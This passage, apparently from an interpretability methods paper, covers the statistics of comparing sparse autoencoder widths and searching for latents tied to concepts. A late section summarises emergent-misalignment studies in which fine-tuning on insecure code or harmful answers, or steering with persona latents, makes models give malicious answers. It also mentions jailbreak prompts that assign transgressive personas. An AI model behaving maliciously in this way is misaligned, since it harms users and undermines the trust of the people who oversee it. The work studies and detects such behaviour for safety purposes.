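Neither an average over randomly selected latents nor a fixed quantile rises with width by chance, because each latent's score is equally noisy however many others there are. On 400 texts, the 99.9th percentile of correlations between unrelated variables is about 0.15 at any width, while the maximum keeps growing. But the average and the quantile can still depend on width, because wide dictionaries contain different kinds of latents. If most of the added latents are rare and specific, the average reflects them even if the common ones haven't changed. Weighting each latent by how often it fires would instead measure how readable the latents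 active on a typical input are.

Averages and quantiles are poor substitutes for the best latent's score when the question is about one concept. The 99.9th percentile is about the fourth-best latent out of 4,096 and about the thousandth-best out of a million, so a dictionary's only French latent has no effect on that percentile.

As a dictionary gets wider, the number of latents above a correlation threshold rises, but their share of the dictionary falls. In the constructed data set, the French latent is equally good in both dictionaries, but the expected number of latents with a correlation above 0.20 with French is 1.1 in the narrow one and 34 in the wide one. Nearly all of those 34 are unrelated to French. The share of latents above the threshold falls from 0.028% to 0.0033%.

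A threshold should at least be high enough that guessing rarely reaches it. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies SAEs on a model that predicts the structures of biological molecules. A judge sees four examples on which a latent fires and one intruder, and has a 20% chance of guessing which is the intruder. The researchers count a latent as interpretable if the judge succeeds at least half the time, which would happen by guessing with a probability of at most 0.001. Of their 141 latents, 61 passed a weaker test at the 5% level, but about seven would be expected to pass even if none were interpretable.

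The share also depends on which latents the researchers sample. In an earlier version of that study, matching latents by firing frequency put all the sampled latents in a high-frequency band where hardly any were clearly interpretable. At the same L0, the latents in a wider dictionary fire less often on average, so its share can change for this reason alone. Comparing latents within the same frequency bands at both widths would show whether firing frequency affects the share.

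*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies two thresholds to SAEs trained on numerical summaries of satellite data. It scores each latent by how well it separates one class of land from other land, using an AUROC that counts separation in either direction. With 2,500 pixels from the class and 2,500 from other land, the score of an unrelated latent that rarely takes tied values has a standard deviation of about 0.008 around 0.5. The threshold for calling a latent aligned is 0.65, which is 18 standard deviations from 0.5, so an unrelated latent is very unlikely to reach it by chance if the pixels are independent. The threshold for calling a latent live is a score above 0.51 for at least one class. An unrelated latent would pass it 22% of the time for any one class, and almost always for at least one of thirty, so this threshold removes only latents that hardly vary.

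For each of 5,000 pairs of contrasting stories, *CE-Bench* takes the largest difference in normalised activation over all latents, and does the same for each subject's difference from the average subject. Its score is the sum of the two, minus a quarter of a sparsity measure, and it rises as width increases from 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Averaging over thousands of pairs makes the score precise but doesn't remove what chance adds to each maximum. Running the same calculation on untrained dictionaries of each width would measure how much of the rise occurs without training.

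For labeled concepts, the share of concepts whose held-out score exceeds a threshold is a better summary than the share of latents. Adding unrelated latents doesn't lower it, and a latent that scored best by luck will usually fail on the held-out texts.

### Testing a correction on data with known features

We don't know the true correlation of every latent on a language model, so we can't check whether a correction recovers the true difference between two widths. Synthetic data makes this check possible. *SynthSAEBench* generates activations from 16,384 known feature directions in 768 dimensions. Some features fire far more often than others, and 10,880 of the features form trees in which a specific feature can fire only when its more general parent does. The published experiments use five seeds per setting but keep the SAE width at 4,096.

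To test the corrections, a researcher could train SAEs of several widths on this data, using the same number of samples and several seeds for each width. The generator produces about 300,000 samples per second on one GPU, so a million labelled samples take a few seconds. With that many, the noise in a correlation is about 0.001, so the researcher can treat the best latent's score as its true value. The researcher could then apply each correction to sets of 400 samples and see which correction comes closest to the known difference. Repeating this for features of different frequencies would show where that correction fails.

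Chanin used the same generator to check whether benchmark scores track SAE quality. When the task was to detect one of the 4,096 most frequent features, single-latent probing scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how well the 35 trained SAEs recovered the true directions. As a negative control, Chanin used rarer features, which SAEs of this width presumably lack, and the correlation fell to 0.01. With probes on 16 latents, however, the control's correlation was 0.23 on the standard data and about 0.7 on versions where features fired more often or varied more in strength, probably because other latents carried indirect information about the missing features. In a study of width, the missing features would also differ between dictionaries, so rhyme-like concepts should come from labels that are random by construction.

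### A reporting protocol

1. For each width, report the number of latents that vary on the labelled texts, the L0, the number of training tokens and the number of seeds. Keep everything except width equal where possible.
2. List everything the search maximises over, including thresholds, layers and checkpoints, and repeat the same search in every null comparison.
3. Divide the documents into search, tuning and test sets before scoring anything.
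4. On the search set, report the best-latent score for every concept with its chance floor and its maxT p-value from at least 999 shuffles of whole documents. Add the score of an untrained dictionary with the same width and L0.
5. On the test set, report the held-out score of each chosen latent. Include concepts with no significant latent, because dropping them separately at each width would compare different sets of concepts.
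6. Repeat the search with half the search set. If the difference between widths changes, part of it comes from how hard the best latent is to find.
7. Give a paired bootstrap range for the difference on each concept, resampling whole documents.
8. Train about five SAEs per width and use about a hundred concepts, and show each run's result as well as the average. With only one SAE per width, limit the conclusion to those particular SAEs.
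9. Show the differences by concept, ordered by held-out score, since an average can combine a real gain on some concepts with a loss on others.

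## What width changes besides chance

Even when a researcher follows this protocol and has enough labels to rule out a failed search, a wide dictionary's best latent for French may score lower on held-out texts than a narrow one's. The wide dictionary may still encode everything about French that the narrow one does, because training spreads concepts over latents differently at different widths, and a single latent's score depends on how they are spread. Researchers have described three patterns in how this changes with width.

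| Pattern | What happens | More common in | Effect on the best latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Several narrow latents replace a broad one | Wide dictionaries | Misses much of the concept |
| Absorption | A general latent stays silent where a specific one fires | Wide dictionaries, low L0 | Misses scattered examples |
| Hedging | One latent mixes correlated features | Narrow dictionaries | Responds partly to other concepts |

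### Splitting

In this constructed example, 200 of 1,000 texts are French. The narrow dictionary has one French latent. The wide one has three, and no text activates more than one of them.

| Latent | Active on French texts | Active on other texts | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: French | 180 | 20 | 0.90 |
| Wide: French news | 80 | 8 | 0.56 |
| Wide: French recipes | 60 | 7 | 0.45 |
| Wide: French fiction | 40 | 5 | 0.33 |
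| Wide: any of the three | 180 | 20 | 0.90 |

The best-latent score falls from 0.90 to 0.56, although the three latents together pick out the same texts as the single one did. In general, if a perfect latent splits into $m$ equal parts that never fire together, each part has a recall of $1/m$ and an F1 of $2/(m+1)$, which is 0.67 for two parts and 0.40 for four. Correlation falls more slowly, roughly as $1/\sqrt{m}$ for a rare concept.

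For a strong concept, this loss is much larger than any gain from chance. The two effects work in opposite directions, so the average could stay flat across widths even when both are present.

*A is for Absorption* found a split inside a single Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 latents, where one latent fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on those that start with a capital "L". To detect such splits, the researchers trained a classifier on the best $k$ latents and then on the best $k+1$, and counted a split if the extra latent raised F1 by more than 0.03.

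Splitting also lowers the number of latents that pass a fixed threshold. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) suggests this as one reason fewer latents passed its tests in a 32,768-latent dictionary on Llama-3.1-8B than in a 16,384-latent dictionary on Gemma-2-9B. The dictionaries belong to different language models, so the comparison can't show that width was responsible.

### Absorption

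Split latents are usually easy to recognise, but absorption is harder to notice because the general latent still looks general. *A is for Absorption* describes a latent that fires on tokens starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but not on the token "short". A second latent that responds to variants of "short" fires there instead. The second latent's cosine similarity with a trained classifier for "starts with S" is only about a fifth of the main latent's. But the second latent activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along the classifier's direction.

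The researchers checked this by removing the second latent's contribution while the model was spelling "short". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the model's output score for the correct letter fell by more than 6 relative to the average for the other letters, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. This drop disappeared when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent.

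The sparsity penalty explains why training produces this arrangement. Let $s$ and $t$ be perpendicular unit directions for "starts with S" and "short". Two latents, one for each direction, reconstruct the token with an activation of 1 each, so the penalty is proportional to 2. One latent in the direction $(s+t)/\sqrt{2}$ gives the same reconstruction with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, so the penalty is lower. The general latent must then be inactive on "short", or the reconstruction would contain $s$ twice.

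This saving is possible because "short" always starts with S. In a toy dataset with four known features, the researchers found no absorption when all four fired independently, but absorption appeared when one could fire only alongside another. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives a related result, that dictionary learning keeps features stable when turning one off doesn't change the range of values the others can take. A general feature and a specific one violate this condition, since turning off "starts with S" forces "short" off too.

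*A is for Absorption* defines the absorption rate as the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the trained classifier gets right. The rate rises with width and with sparsity, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports averages up to about 0.35. For an otherwise perfect latent, a rate of 0.35 would reduce recall to 0.65 and F1 to 0.79. The true rate is probably higher, because the measure counts only cases where the main latent doesn't activate at all and one other latent clearly takes over.

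### Hedging

Narrow dictionaries have the opposite problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that a dictionary with too few latents mixes correlated features together because this reduces reconstruction error. In one toy case, the dictionary has a single latent. A general feature occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with a specific feature on another 10%. If the latent points exactly along the general feature, the average squared error is 0.10. Mixing in about 0.3 of the specific feature for each unit of the general one lowers the error to 0.07. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this, since the latent fires on the same inputs either way. When two features are negatively correlated, the latent for one acquires a negative component of the feature that has no latent.

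To measure hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training. They also trained the original for the same number of additional tokens. If $\delta_i$ is the resulting difference between the two versions of decoder direction $i$, the hedging degree is

$$h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\big\lVert \mathrm{Proj}(\delta_i, W_{\mathrm{new}})\big\rVert - \big\lVert \mathrm{Proj}(\delta_i, W_{\mathrm{rand}})\big\rVert\Big)$$

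The first term is the part of the difference along the new latents, and the second is the part along 64 random directions. A positive value means the old latents contained pieces of the new ones. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the hedging degree was far higher at widths of 4,096 and below than at larger widths, but was still above zero at 65,536.

Widening a dictionary tends to replace hedging with absorption. Matryoshka SAEs contain narrow inner dictionaries, which reduce absorption but increase hedging. Chanin and colleagues weighted each inner dictionary's training loss at about three quarters of the next larger one's, which improved probing scores over both standard Matryoshka and ordinary SAEs.

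### Stitching dictionaries of different sizes

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked which latents in a larger dictionary are new and which rework old ones. They used eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two from Gemma Scope. They compared dictionaries in pairs, and for each latent in the larger one, they found the highest cosine between its decoder direction and any decoder direction in the smaller one. They called the latent novel if this cosine was below 0.7 for GPT-2 or 0.4 for Gemma, and a reconstruction latent otherwise. Both thresholds are too high for random directions to reach.

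They then stitched the dictionaries together by moving latents from the larger one into the smaller. Adding a novel latent usually reduced the reconstruction error. Adding a reconstruction latent usually increased it, because the dictionary then represented the same information twice, so they used these latents to replace their counterparts in the smaller dictionary instead. In these steps they went from 768 latents to 12,288, and on average both additions and swaps reduced the error.

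Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were novel relative to the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", for which the smallest dictionary has no close match. Smaller dictionaries therefore lack some information, and a wide dictionary can have a real advantage for concepts that a narrow one leaves out.

Latents in larger dictionaries often represent combinations of features. For pictures of shapes in three colours and three forms, a small dictionary might have six latents, one per colour and one per form, while a larger one might have nine, one per combination. If all combinations are equally common, the best latent for "blue" in the larger dictionary fires on only a third of the blue shapes, so its F1 is 0.50, compared with 1.00 in the smaller dictionary.

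To look for composite latents, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the dictionary with 49,152 latents. The second SAE broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that include science, famous people and German. Using about four parts per latent, it explained 55% of the variance in the directions, so the decomposition is far from complete. The parts resembled latents from an ordinary dictionary similar in size to the second SAE.

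Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width yields a unique, complete set of indivisible features, and they recommend choosing the width to suit the task. They studied only two language models and did not include the very largest dictionaries. If they are right, the choice of labels can decide which width scores best, because broad labels such as "French" will tend to favour narrow dictionaries and specific ones such as "French recipes" will tend to favour wide ones. A fair set of labels should therefore include both kinds.

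### Matching L0

L0 also affects how latents divide up concepts, so a difference in L0 can look like an effect of width. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained dictionaries on synthetic data with 50 correlated features, of which 11 were active on average. The dictionary with an L0 of 11 recovered the features, and the one with an L0 of 18 still learned many of them correctly, but at an L0 of 5 every latent was a mixture of features. Reconstruction error would not have revealed this problem, because at an L0 of 5 the mixed latents had a lower error (2.73) than a dictionary built from the true features (4.88).

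The right L0 for a language model is unknown. As a guide, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the average absolute cosine between decoder directions:

$$c_{\mathrm{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{N}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\big|\cos(w_i, w_j)\big|$$

Latents that mix in the same features have more similar directions, which raises the average similarity between latents. In dictionaries of 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, this average rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and probing scores peaked near the same L0. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100. The curve can be nearly flat over a wide range, so the researchers consider the average better for ruling out an L0 that is too low than for finding the best one.

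The best L0 also depends on the measure. In *A is for Absorption*, single latents detected first letters best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma-2-2B's layers and 50 to 100 in the second half. Low L0 gave latents with high precision and low recall, and high L0 gave the reverse.

A comparison of widths should at least use equal L0. TopK SAEs let researchers set L0 directly, but SAEs with a sparsity penalty need some tuning. Leask and colleagues used the same penalty for all eight GPT-2 dictionaries, and L0 still varied from 35 to 44. Even equal L0 may not suit both widths equally well, because a wide dictionary that covers more features may need more active latents per input, while one with many composites may need fewer.

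It is therefore better to train each width at several L0 values, such as 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320, and compare the whole curves. Suppose the narrow dictionary scores 0.70 at an L0 of 40 and 0.66 at 160, while the wide one scores 0.62 and 0.74. Testing at only one of these values would hide the fact that the better width depends on L0. Comparing each width at its own best L0 is also reasonable, as long as the researcher chooses that L0 on the tuning texts, because this choice is another maximum. Each SAE should be trained from scratch, because in the synthetic test, dictionaries that began with too low an L0 kept many wrong latents even after the researchers raised it to the correct value.

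### Matching a concept to a group of latents

The natural remedy for splitting is to match the concept to a small group of latents and count the group as active when any member is. Trying every group to find the best one is impractical, because 65,536 latents form about 47 trillion groups of three, and a dictionary 16 times as wide forms about 4,096 times as many.

Klotz and colleagues use a greedy search instead, which works as follows.

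1. Find the latent that best matches the examples of the concept not yet covered, and add it to the group.
2. Remove the examples on which it fires from the uncovered set.
3. Repeat until the group reaches its maximum size or a new latent no longer improves the group's F1.

For the first step they recommend a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision, because latents added later can make up for low recall. In the French example above, the search picks the latents for news, recipes and fiction in turn, and the group's F1 rises from 0.56 to 0.79 and then 0.90. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 latents per group in one TopK dictionary, half of the bird attributes used five or fewer.

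The drawback is a much higher chance floor. In the next constructed example, ten of 100 texts are French, and each latent fires on three texts chosen at random, independently of the other latents and of the texts' language. The values are averages over repeated searches.

| Width | Best single latent, F1 | Greedy group of three, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 65,536 | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.46 | 0.95 |

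A single latent can't exceed 0.46, because it covers at most three of the ten French texts. But among 65,536 latents, about 49 fire only on French texts by luck, and three of them together can often cover nine of the ten. Multiplying $N$ by three would badly underestimate the floor, because although the greedy search examines at most three times as many scores as a search for one latent, each step uses the labels to look for French texts that the earlier latents missed. An effective number of latents estimated from the scores of single latents would be wrong for the same reason.

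The permutation test has to repeat the greedy search for a group of latents under every label permutation, with the same matching score, maximum group size and stopping rule. It tests whether any latent in the dictionary is related to the concept. A low p-value doesn't show that every latent in the selected group is related to it, so a group of three could include two related latents and one selected by chance.

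The researcher should score the chosen group as a fixed unit on held-out texts. Plotting this score against the maximum group size for both widths helps identify splitting. If the wide dictionary scores lower with one latent but catches up with three, splitting probably explains most of the gap. Small groups help less with absorption, because adding the latent for "short" to the group for "starts with S" recovers only one word.

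### Measuring latents at the same tokens

Researchers also compare dictionaries by switching off a latent, usually at the token where it activates most strongly, and measuring how much the model's output changes. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, points out that this token depends on the dictionary, so the comparison often measures matching latents at different tokens. Among six released Gemma Scope dictionaries of three widths, latents with similar decoder directions had the same strongest token only 30% to 48% of the time, depending on the pair of dictionaries.

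To find out how much this matters, Noël trained six dictionaries on each of two Gemma models. The six dictionaries for each model started from the same random weights, so that each latent would have a counterpart in the others, and differed in one training choice, such as the learning rate or L0. Noël measured each latent's effect first at the tokens where it fired most strongly in each dictionary, and then at tokens where it fired in all six. The table gives the share of variance that a researcher would attribute to differences between dictionaries in particular latents' effects.

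| Model | Each dictionary's own tokens | Shared tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.9% | 2.4% |

The 0.0% means the share was too small to distinguish from zero. With another rule for choosing shared tokens, the result for Gemma-3-1B was 6.3%, so the size of the correction depends partly on the rule. The comparison covers only latents with suitable shared tokens, about half of those tested on the larger model and a third on the smaller. The experiment shows that the choice of token can create apparent disagreement. Because all six dictionaries in each set had the same width, it does not show how much of a difference between widths that choice would explain.

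More text makes the problem worse. As the evaluation set grew 16-fold, the share of latents with the same strongest token in two dictionaries fell from 18% to 10% on Gemma-2-2B, because each latent's strongest token came from a larger set. A fair comparison should test both latents on the same several tokens, at which both fire. It should also divide each effect by the size of the change made to the activations. In one of Noël's comparisons, this division reversed which dictionary had the larger effects.

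### Comparing whole dictionaries without a maximum

Another approach compares all the latents at once. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, use optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. Each latent gets a weight equal to its share of the dictionary's total squared activation, with all decoder directions scaled to length one. If $z_j$ is a latent in the first dictionary and $z'_k$ one in the second, the weights and the cost of matching them are

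$$a_j = \frac{E[z_j^2]}{\sum_l E[z_l^2]}, \qquad b_k = \frac{E[z_k'^2]}{\sum_l E[z_l'^2]}, \qquad c_{jk} = 2\left(1 - \frac{E[z_j z'_k]}{\sqrt{E[z_j^2]\,E[z_k'^2]}}\right)$$

The cost is 0 for latents with proportional activations and 2 for latents that never fire together. A transport plan $P$ states how much of each latent's weight goes to each latent in the other dictionary. Its rows must sum to $a$ and its columns to $b$. The method chooses

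$$P_\varepsilon = \arg\min_P \sum_{j,k} c_{jk} P_{jk} + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, a \otimes b)$$

The second term, with $\varepsilon > 0$, penalises plans that concentrate weight on a few pairs. The distance between the dictionaries is then $D = \sum_{j,k} c_{jk} P_{jk}$. This sums over all pairs of latents, so one latent that does well by chance can't determine it.

The plan can represent splitting directly. If we match only the French latents in the constructed example, and all activations are equally strong, 44% of the narrow latent's weight goes to news, 34% to recipes and 22% to fiction. The average cost is still about 0.8, even though the three latents together carry the same information as the narrow one. A large $D$ can therefore mean that two dictionaries arrange the same information differently.

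To compute confidence bands, Suvorikova and colleagues resample whole documents and recompute the weights, costs and plan each time. They set the bands so that about 95% of the time, all the reported quantities fall inside them at once. This bootstrap works where bootstrapping the best-latent score fails, because with $\varepsilon > 0$ the plan changes smoothly with averages over documents. In one synthetic test, the 95% bands had 94.5% to 95.5% coverage, but coverage was much lower when a few rare documents had a large influence. The bands don't include variation between training runs, because the bootstrap keeps the trained SAEs fixed.

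The theory assumes that the number of documents is large while the dictionary size stays fixed, and the experiments compare seeds at equal widths of up to 6,144 latents. Applying the method across very different widths would be demanding because a plan between 65,536 latents and a million has about 69 billion entries.

$D$ is of little use for studying a single concept. It is calculated without labels, and it measures how different two dictionaries are, not which is better. A French latent with 0.01% of its dictionary's weight contributes at most 0.0002 to $D$, however well the other dictionary matches it. The latent's row of the plan is more useful because it lists likely counterparts, from which a group could be chosen without another search through the labels. But finding the French latent in the first place and checking whether its counterparts detect French both require labelled texts.

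## Searching for safety-relevant latents

A researcher looking for a latent tied to deception, harmful intent or misalignment may have only a few dozen clear examples, whereas labelled French texts are easy to collect. The researcher also can't know in advance which layer, dictionary width or kind of prompt will show the concept best, and so tends to try several of each. Searching through many options with so few examples makes it more likely that the best latent scores highly by chance.

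### The family of tests

The family of tests consists of every score that could have been selected as the best. In a hypothetical example, a researcher looks for a deception latent at five layers, with dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 latents at each layer. The researcher scores each latent on two sets of prompts, once with the mean of its activations over the tokens of a text and once with the maximum. This gives $5 \times 81{,}920 \times 2 \times 2 = 1{,}638{,}400$ scores, 100 times as many as searching one 16,384-latent dictionary with one set of prompts and one way of combining activations.

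Searches that found nothing also count toward the total, because the researcher would have reported a latent from any search that found one. The example contains 40 searches. If they were independent and each had a familywise error rate (FWER) of 5%, the chance of at least one false positive would be 87%.

A maxT test corrects for all 40 searches if it repeats them on every shuffle. Within a prompt set, each shuffle must use the same shuffled labels for every layer, width and pooling method. MDRC's *Estimating Statistical Power When Using Multiple Testing Procedures*, a guide for evaluations of social programmes, recommends specifying all tests and the correction in advance. This also stops researchers from adding more searches after disappointing results.

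### Two searches for misaligned personas

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) searched for its cause in OpenAI's GPT-4o, using an SAE with 2.1 million latents at the middle layer.

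1. They ran the original model and nine misaligned versions on 44 prompts that tend to elicit misaligned answers, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen.
2. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 latents at a fixed strength, and had another model grade the answers.
3. For the 40 latents with the strongest effect, they tried 15 strengths and kept the highest at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.
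4. They studied the ten latents that then caused the most misalignment.

The strongest of the ten latents fires on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Steering towards it made GPT-4o malicious, and steering away from it made the misaligned versions behave better. It ranked tenth by activation. None of the nine latents ranked above it reached the final ten, while one of the final ten had ranked 573rd. If the researchers had kept only the top-ranked latent, they would have missed all ten.

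The evidence therefore comes from the steering rather than the ranking. However, the ten latents were selected from 1,000 and judged on the same 44 prompts used to rank them, so their measured effects are probably somewhat too high. A check on other data supports the leading latent, whose peak activation separated jailbreak prompts that assign the model a transgressive persona from ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.96.

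OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* also examined the other end of the ranking, the latents whose activation had fallen most. Steering with the first of these brought the misalignment score below 1%. A p-value for a latent at either end would have to account for the search at both ends.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search on four open models. They fine-tuned each model on harmful and on harmless answers in three domains (medicine, law and security) and ranked latents by the difference in mean activation between the two versions.

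| | Wang and colleagues | Vetter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Latents ranked | 2.1 million at one layer | About 1.4 million at nine layers of four models |
| Score | Rise in mean activation after misaligned fine-tuning | Difference in mean activation between misaligned and benign versions |
| Prompts used for ranking | 44 | 44 |
| Shortlist | Top 1,000 | Top and bottom 200 per domain |
| How they chose latents to steer | Steered the whole shortlist | Read descriptions and chose about 30 per model |
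| Latents that caused misalignment | Kept the strongest 10 | 25 of 126 |

Vetter and colleagues computed about 4.3 million differences across three domains. They confirmed their choice of latents by steering the model on eight open-ended questions, with 30 answers to each. Steering with one latent in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after misaligned fine-tuning.

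For three of the models, they also steered with 50 latents drawn at random from the top 200. They recorded the highest misalignment rate each latent produced while the model stayed coherent. This averaged 0.2% or less for the random latents and 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen ones. They tested promising latents at some extra steering strengths, which gives those latents a slight advantage, but hardly enough to explain a gap this large. The control shows that choosing latents by description helped, but not whether the ranking did, because the random latents also came from the top 200. Within the top 200, a latent's rank did not predict its steering effect.

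### What width costs in labelled texts

Suppose the score is a correlation with noise of $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the researcher applies a Bonferroni correction to $m$ tests. A latent with true correlation $\theta$ passes with 80% probability when

$$n \approx \left(\frac{z_{\alpha/m} + 0.84}{\theta}\right)^2$$

Here $z_{\alpha/m}$ is the value that a standard Gaussian exceeds with probability $\alpha/m$, and 0.84 is the margin needed for 80% power. The table uses $\alpha = 0.05$ and counts only positive correlations.

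| Tests in the family | $z_{\alpha/m}$ | Texts for $\theta = 0.2$ | Texts for $\theta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (latent named in advance) | 1.64 | 155 | 619 |
| 16,384 | 4.52 | 720 | 2,878 |
| 1,048,576 | 5.34 | 954 | 3,816 |
| 1,638,400 (the deception search above) | 5.42 | 979 | 3,916 |

A more careful calculation uses Fisher's z transformation, described in *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients*, to account for the smaller noise in larger correlations. For $\theta = 0.2$, it gives 154, 704 and 932 texts in the first three rows.

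A latent that someone else has already identified is very useful, because testing it on new texts takes 155 labels at any dictionary width. Not knowing which of 16,384 latents to test raises the number of texts needed almost fivefold. Making the dictionary another 64 times wider adds only a third more.

### Rare behaviours

These figures assume that half the texts show the behaviour. A correlation of 0.2 then means the latent's average activation differs by about 0.4 standard deviations between texts that show the behaviour and texts that don't. If the difference stays the same but only a share $p$ of texts show the behaviour, the correlation shrinks to about $0.4\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

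| Share of texts with the behaviour | Latent named in advance | 16,384 latents | 1,048,576 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 155 | 720 | 954 |
| 10% | 430 | 2,000 | 2,650 |
| 1% | 3,900 | 18,200 | 24,100 |

In the last row, about 180 of the 18,200 texts and about 240 of the 24,100 are positive. Adding negatives can't reduce the number of positives needed much below that. With only 35 positives and unlimited negatives, a latent found by searching 16,384 would need a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations to pass, while a latent named in advance would need 0.42.

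The Gaussian formula also becomes unreliable with so few positives, because one or two texts can determine a latent's score. In the extreme case of two positives among 1,000 texts, there are 499,500 possible pairs, so even a latent that ranks both positives first has a permutation p-value of $2.0 \times 10^{-6}$. That is below the Bonferroni threshold for 16,384 latents but above the threshold for a million.

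Geneticists have the same problem with rare diseases. According to *Accounting for multiple comparisons in a genome-wide association study (GWAS)*, a Bonferroni correction misses too many real effects when cases are hard to collect. AI researchers can produce more cases by instructing a model to deceive, but the best latent may then respond to the instruction instead of the deception. Two hundred transcripts from five scenarios may also provide little more evidence than five examples, so a valid shuffle has to keep each scenario's transcripts together.

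### Choosing between FWER and FDR

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts a neuroscience experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it pictures of people. Standard analyses of the time found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. A search for a deception latent can produce a false positive that looks just as plausible. An audit team might spend weeks interpreting that latent, or build a monitor on it and stop looking for a better one.

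A miss has a different cost: the hazard stays in the model, and no result prompts anyone to look again. Strict control of the FWER makes misses more common. A less strict option is to control the false discovery rate (FDR). If $R$ is the number of latents declared positive and $V$ the number of null latents among them, then

$$\mathrm{FDR} = E\left[\frac{V}{\max(R, 1)}\right]$$

The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $k\alpha/N$, and labels the first $k$ latents positive. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence.

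In a constructed example, a researcher uses 400 texts to search a dictionary of 16,384 independent latents, 100 of which have a true correlation of 0.2 with the concept. Bonferroni's method at 5% finds about 30 of the 100 and almost never adds a false one. Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% finds about 76 and adds about eight false ones. If steering with a latent takes little effort, finding 46 more real latents is worth eight wasted tests.

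The gain from FDR control depends on many latents being related to the concept. If only one of the 16,384 were, Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% would find it about 35% of the time, against 30% for Bonferroni at 5%, and that difference comes from the looser $\alpha$. A single deception latent is therefore about as hard to find under FDR control as under FWER control at the same $\alpha$.

Even with an FDR of 10%, the error rate can be much higher among the latents that matter most for safety. Suppose 90 of 100 selected latents respond to words such as "lie" and "trick", and the other ten seem to track deception without such words. All ten could be false discoveries while the overall share stays at 10%. A researcher who plans to rely on one particular latent needs FWER control or a fresh test of that latent alone.

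Neither error rate counts a redundant latent as false. *From Tokens to Policy* (Cadei, Otchere and colleagues, 2026) uses SAE latents as candidates for the characteristics that change a policy's effect. A latent for one characteristic often carries traces of another, and tests of one latent at a time detect weaker traces as the sample grows. On photographs of faces, with simulated effects that depended only on hats and glasses, the share of these tests' selections that were correct fell sharply as the researchers added data. They avoid this by testing what each candidate adds to the latents already selected, at level $\alpha$ divided by the number of remaining candidates, and then removing any selected latents that have become redundant.

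### Knockoffs for sentiment latents

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) controls the FDR with knockoffs, synthetic copies of the latents. A valid set of copies has the same correlations as the originals, and swapping any latent with its copy leaves the joint distribution unchanged. The method makes the copies without using the labels, so they carry no information about the concept beyond what is in the originals.

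The researcher fits one classifier to the originals and copies together and compares the sizes of their weights:

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

For a null latent, $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. Let $R(t)$ be the number of latents that a cut-off of $t$ would select, which are those with $W_j$ of at least $t$, and let $L(t)$ be the number with $W_j$ of $-t$ or lower. Then $L(t)$ estimates how many of the selected latents are null. The procedure uses the smallest $t$ for which

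$$1 + L(t) \le q\, R(t)$$

where $q$ is the target FDR. Enkhbayar applied this to 4,096 film-review sentences with positive or negative labels, and to an SAE with 32,768 latents on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. The method needs more texts than latents to estimate the correlations, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 latents with the highest average activation. At $q = 0.1$, the procedure selected 129 of them.

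The main weakness is the model that generates the copies. Enkhbayar draws them from a Gaussian distribution, but SAE activations are often exactly zero and otherwise positive. A latent that fires on 5% of sentences gets a copy that is almost never zero, so the classifier can distinguish the two even if neither has any link to sentiment. *Knockoffs for the mass* (2018) calls the assumption that a fitted model matches the real distribution very strong. *Rejoinder* (2019) reports that knockoffs are usually quite robust to such errors, but cites examples in which a wrong model produced too many false positives. This experiment doesn't show whether knockoffs are robust for SAE latents. Repeating it with shuffled labels would help, since every selected latent would then be a false positive.

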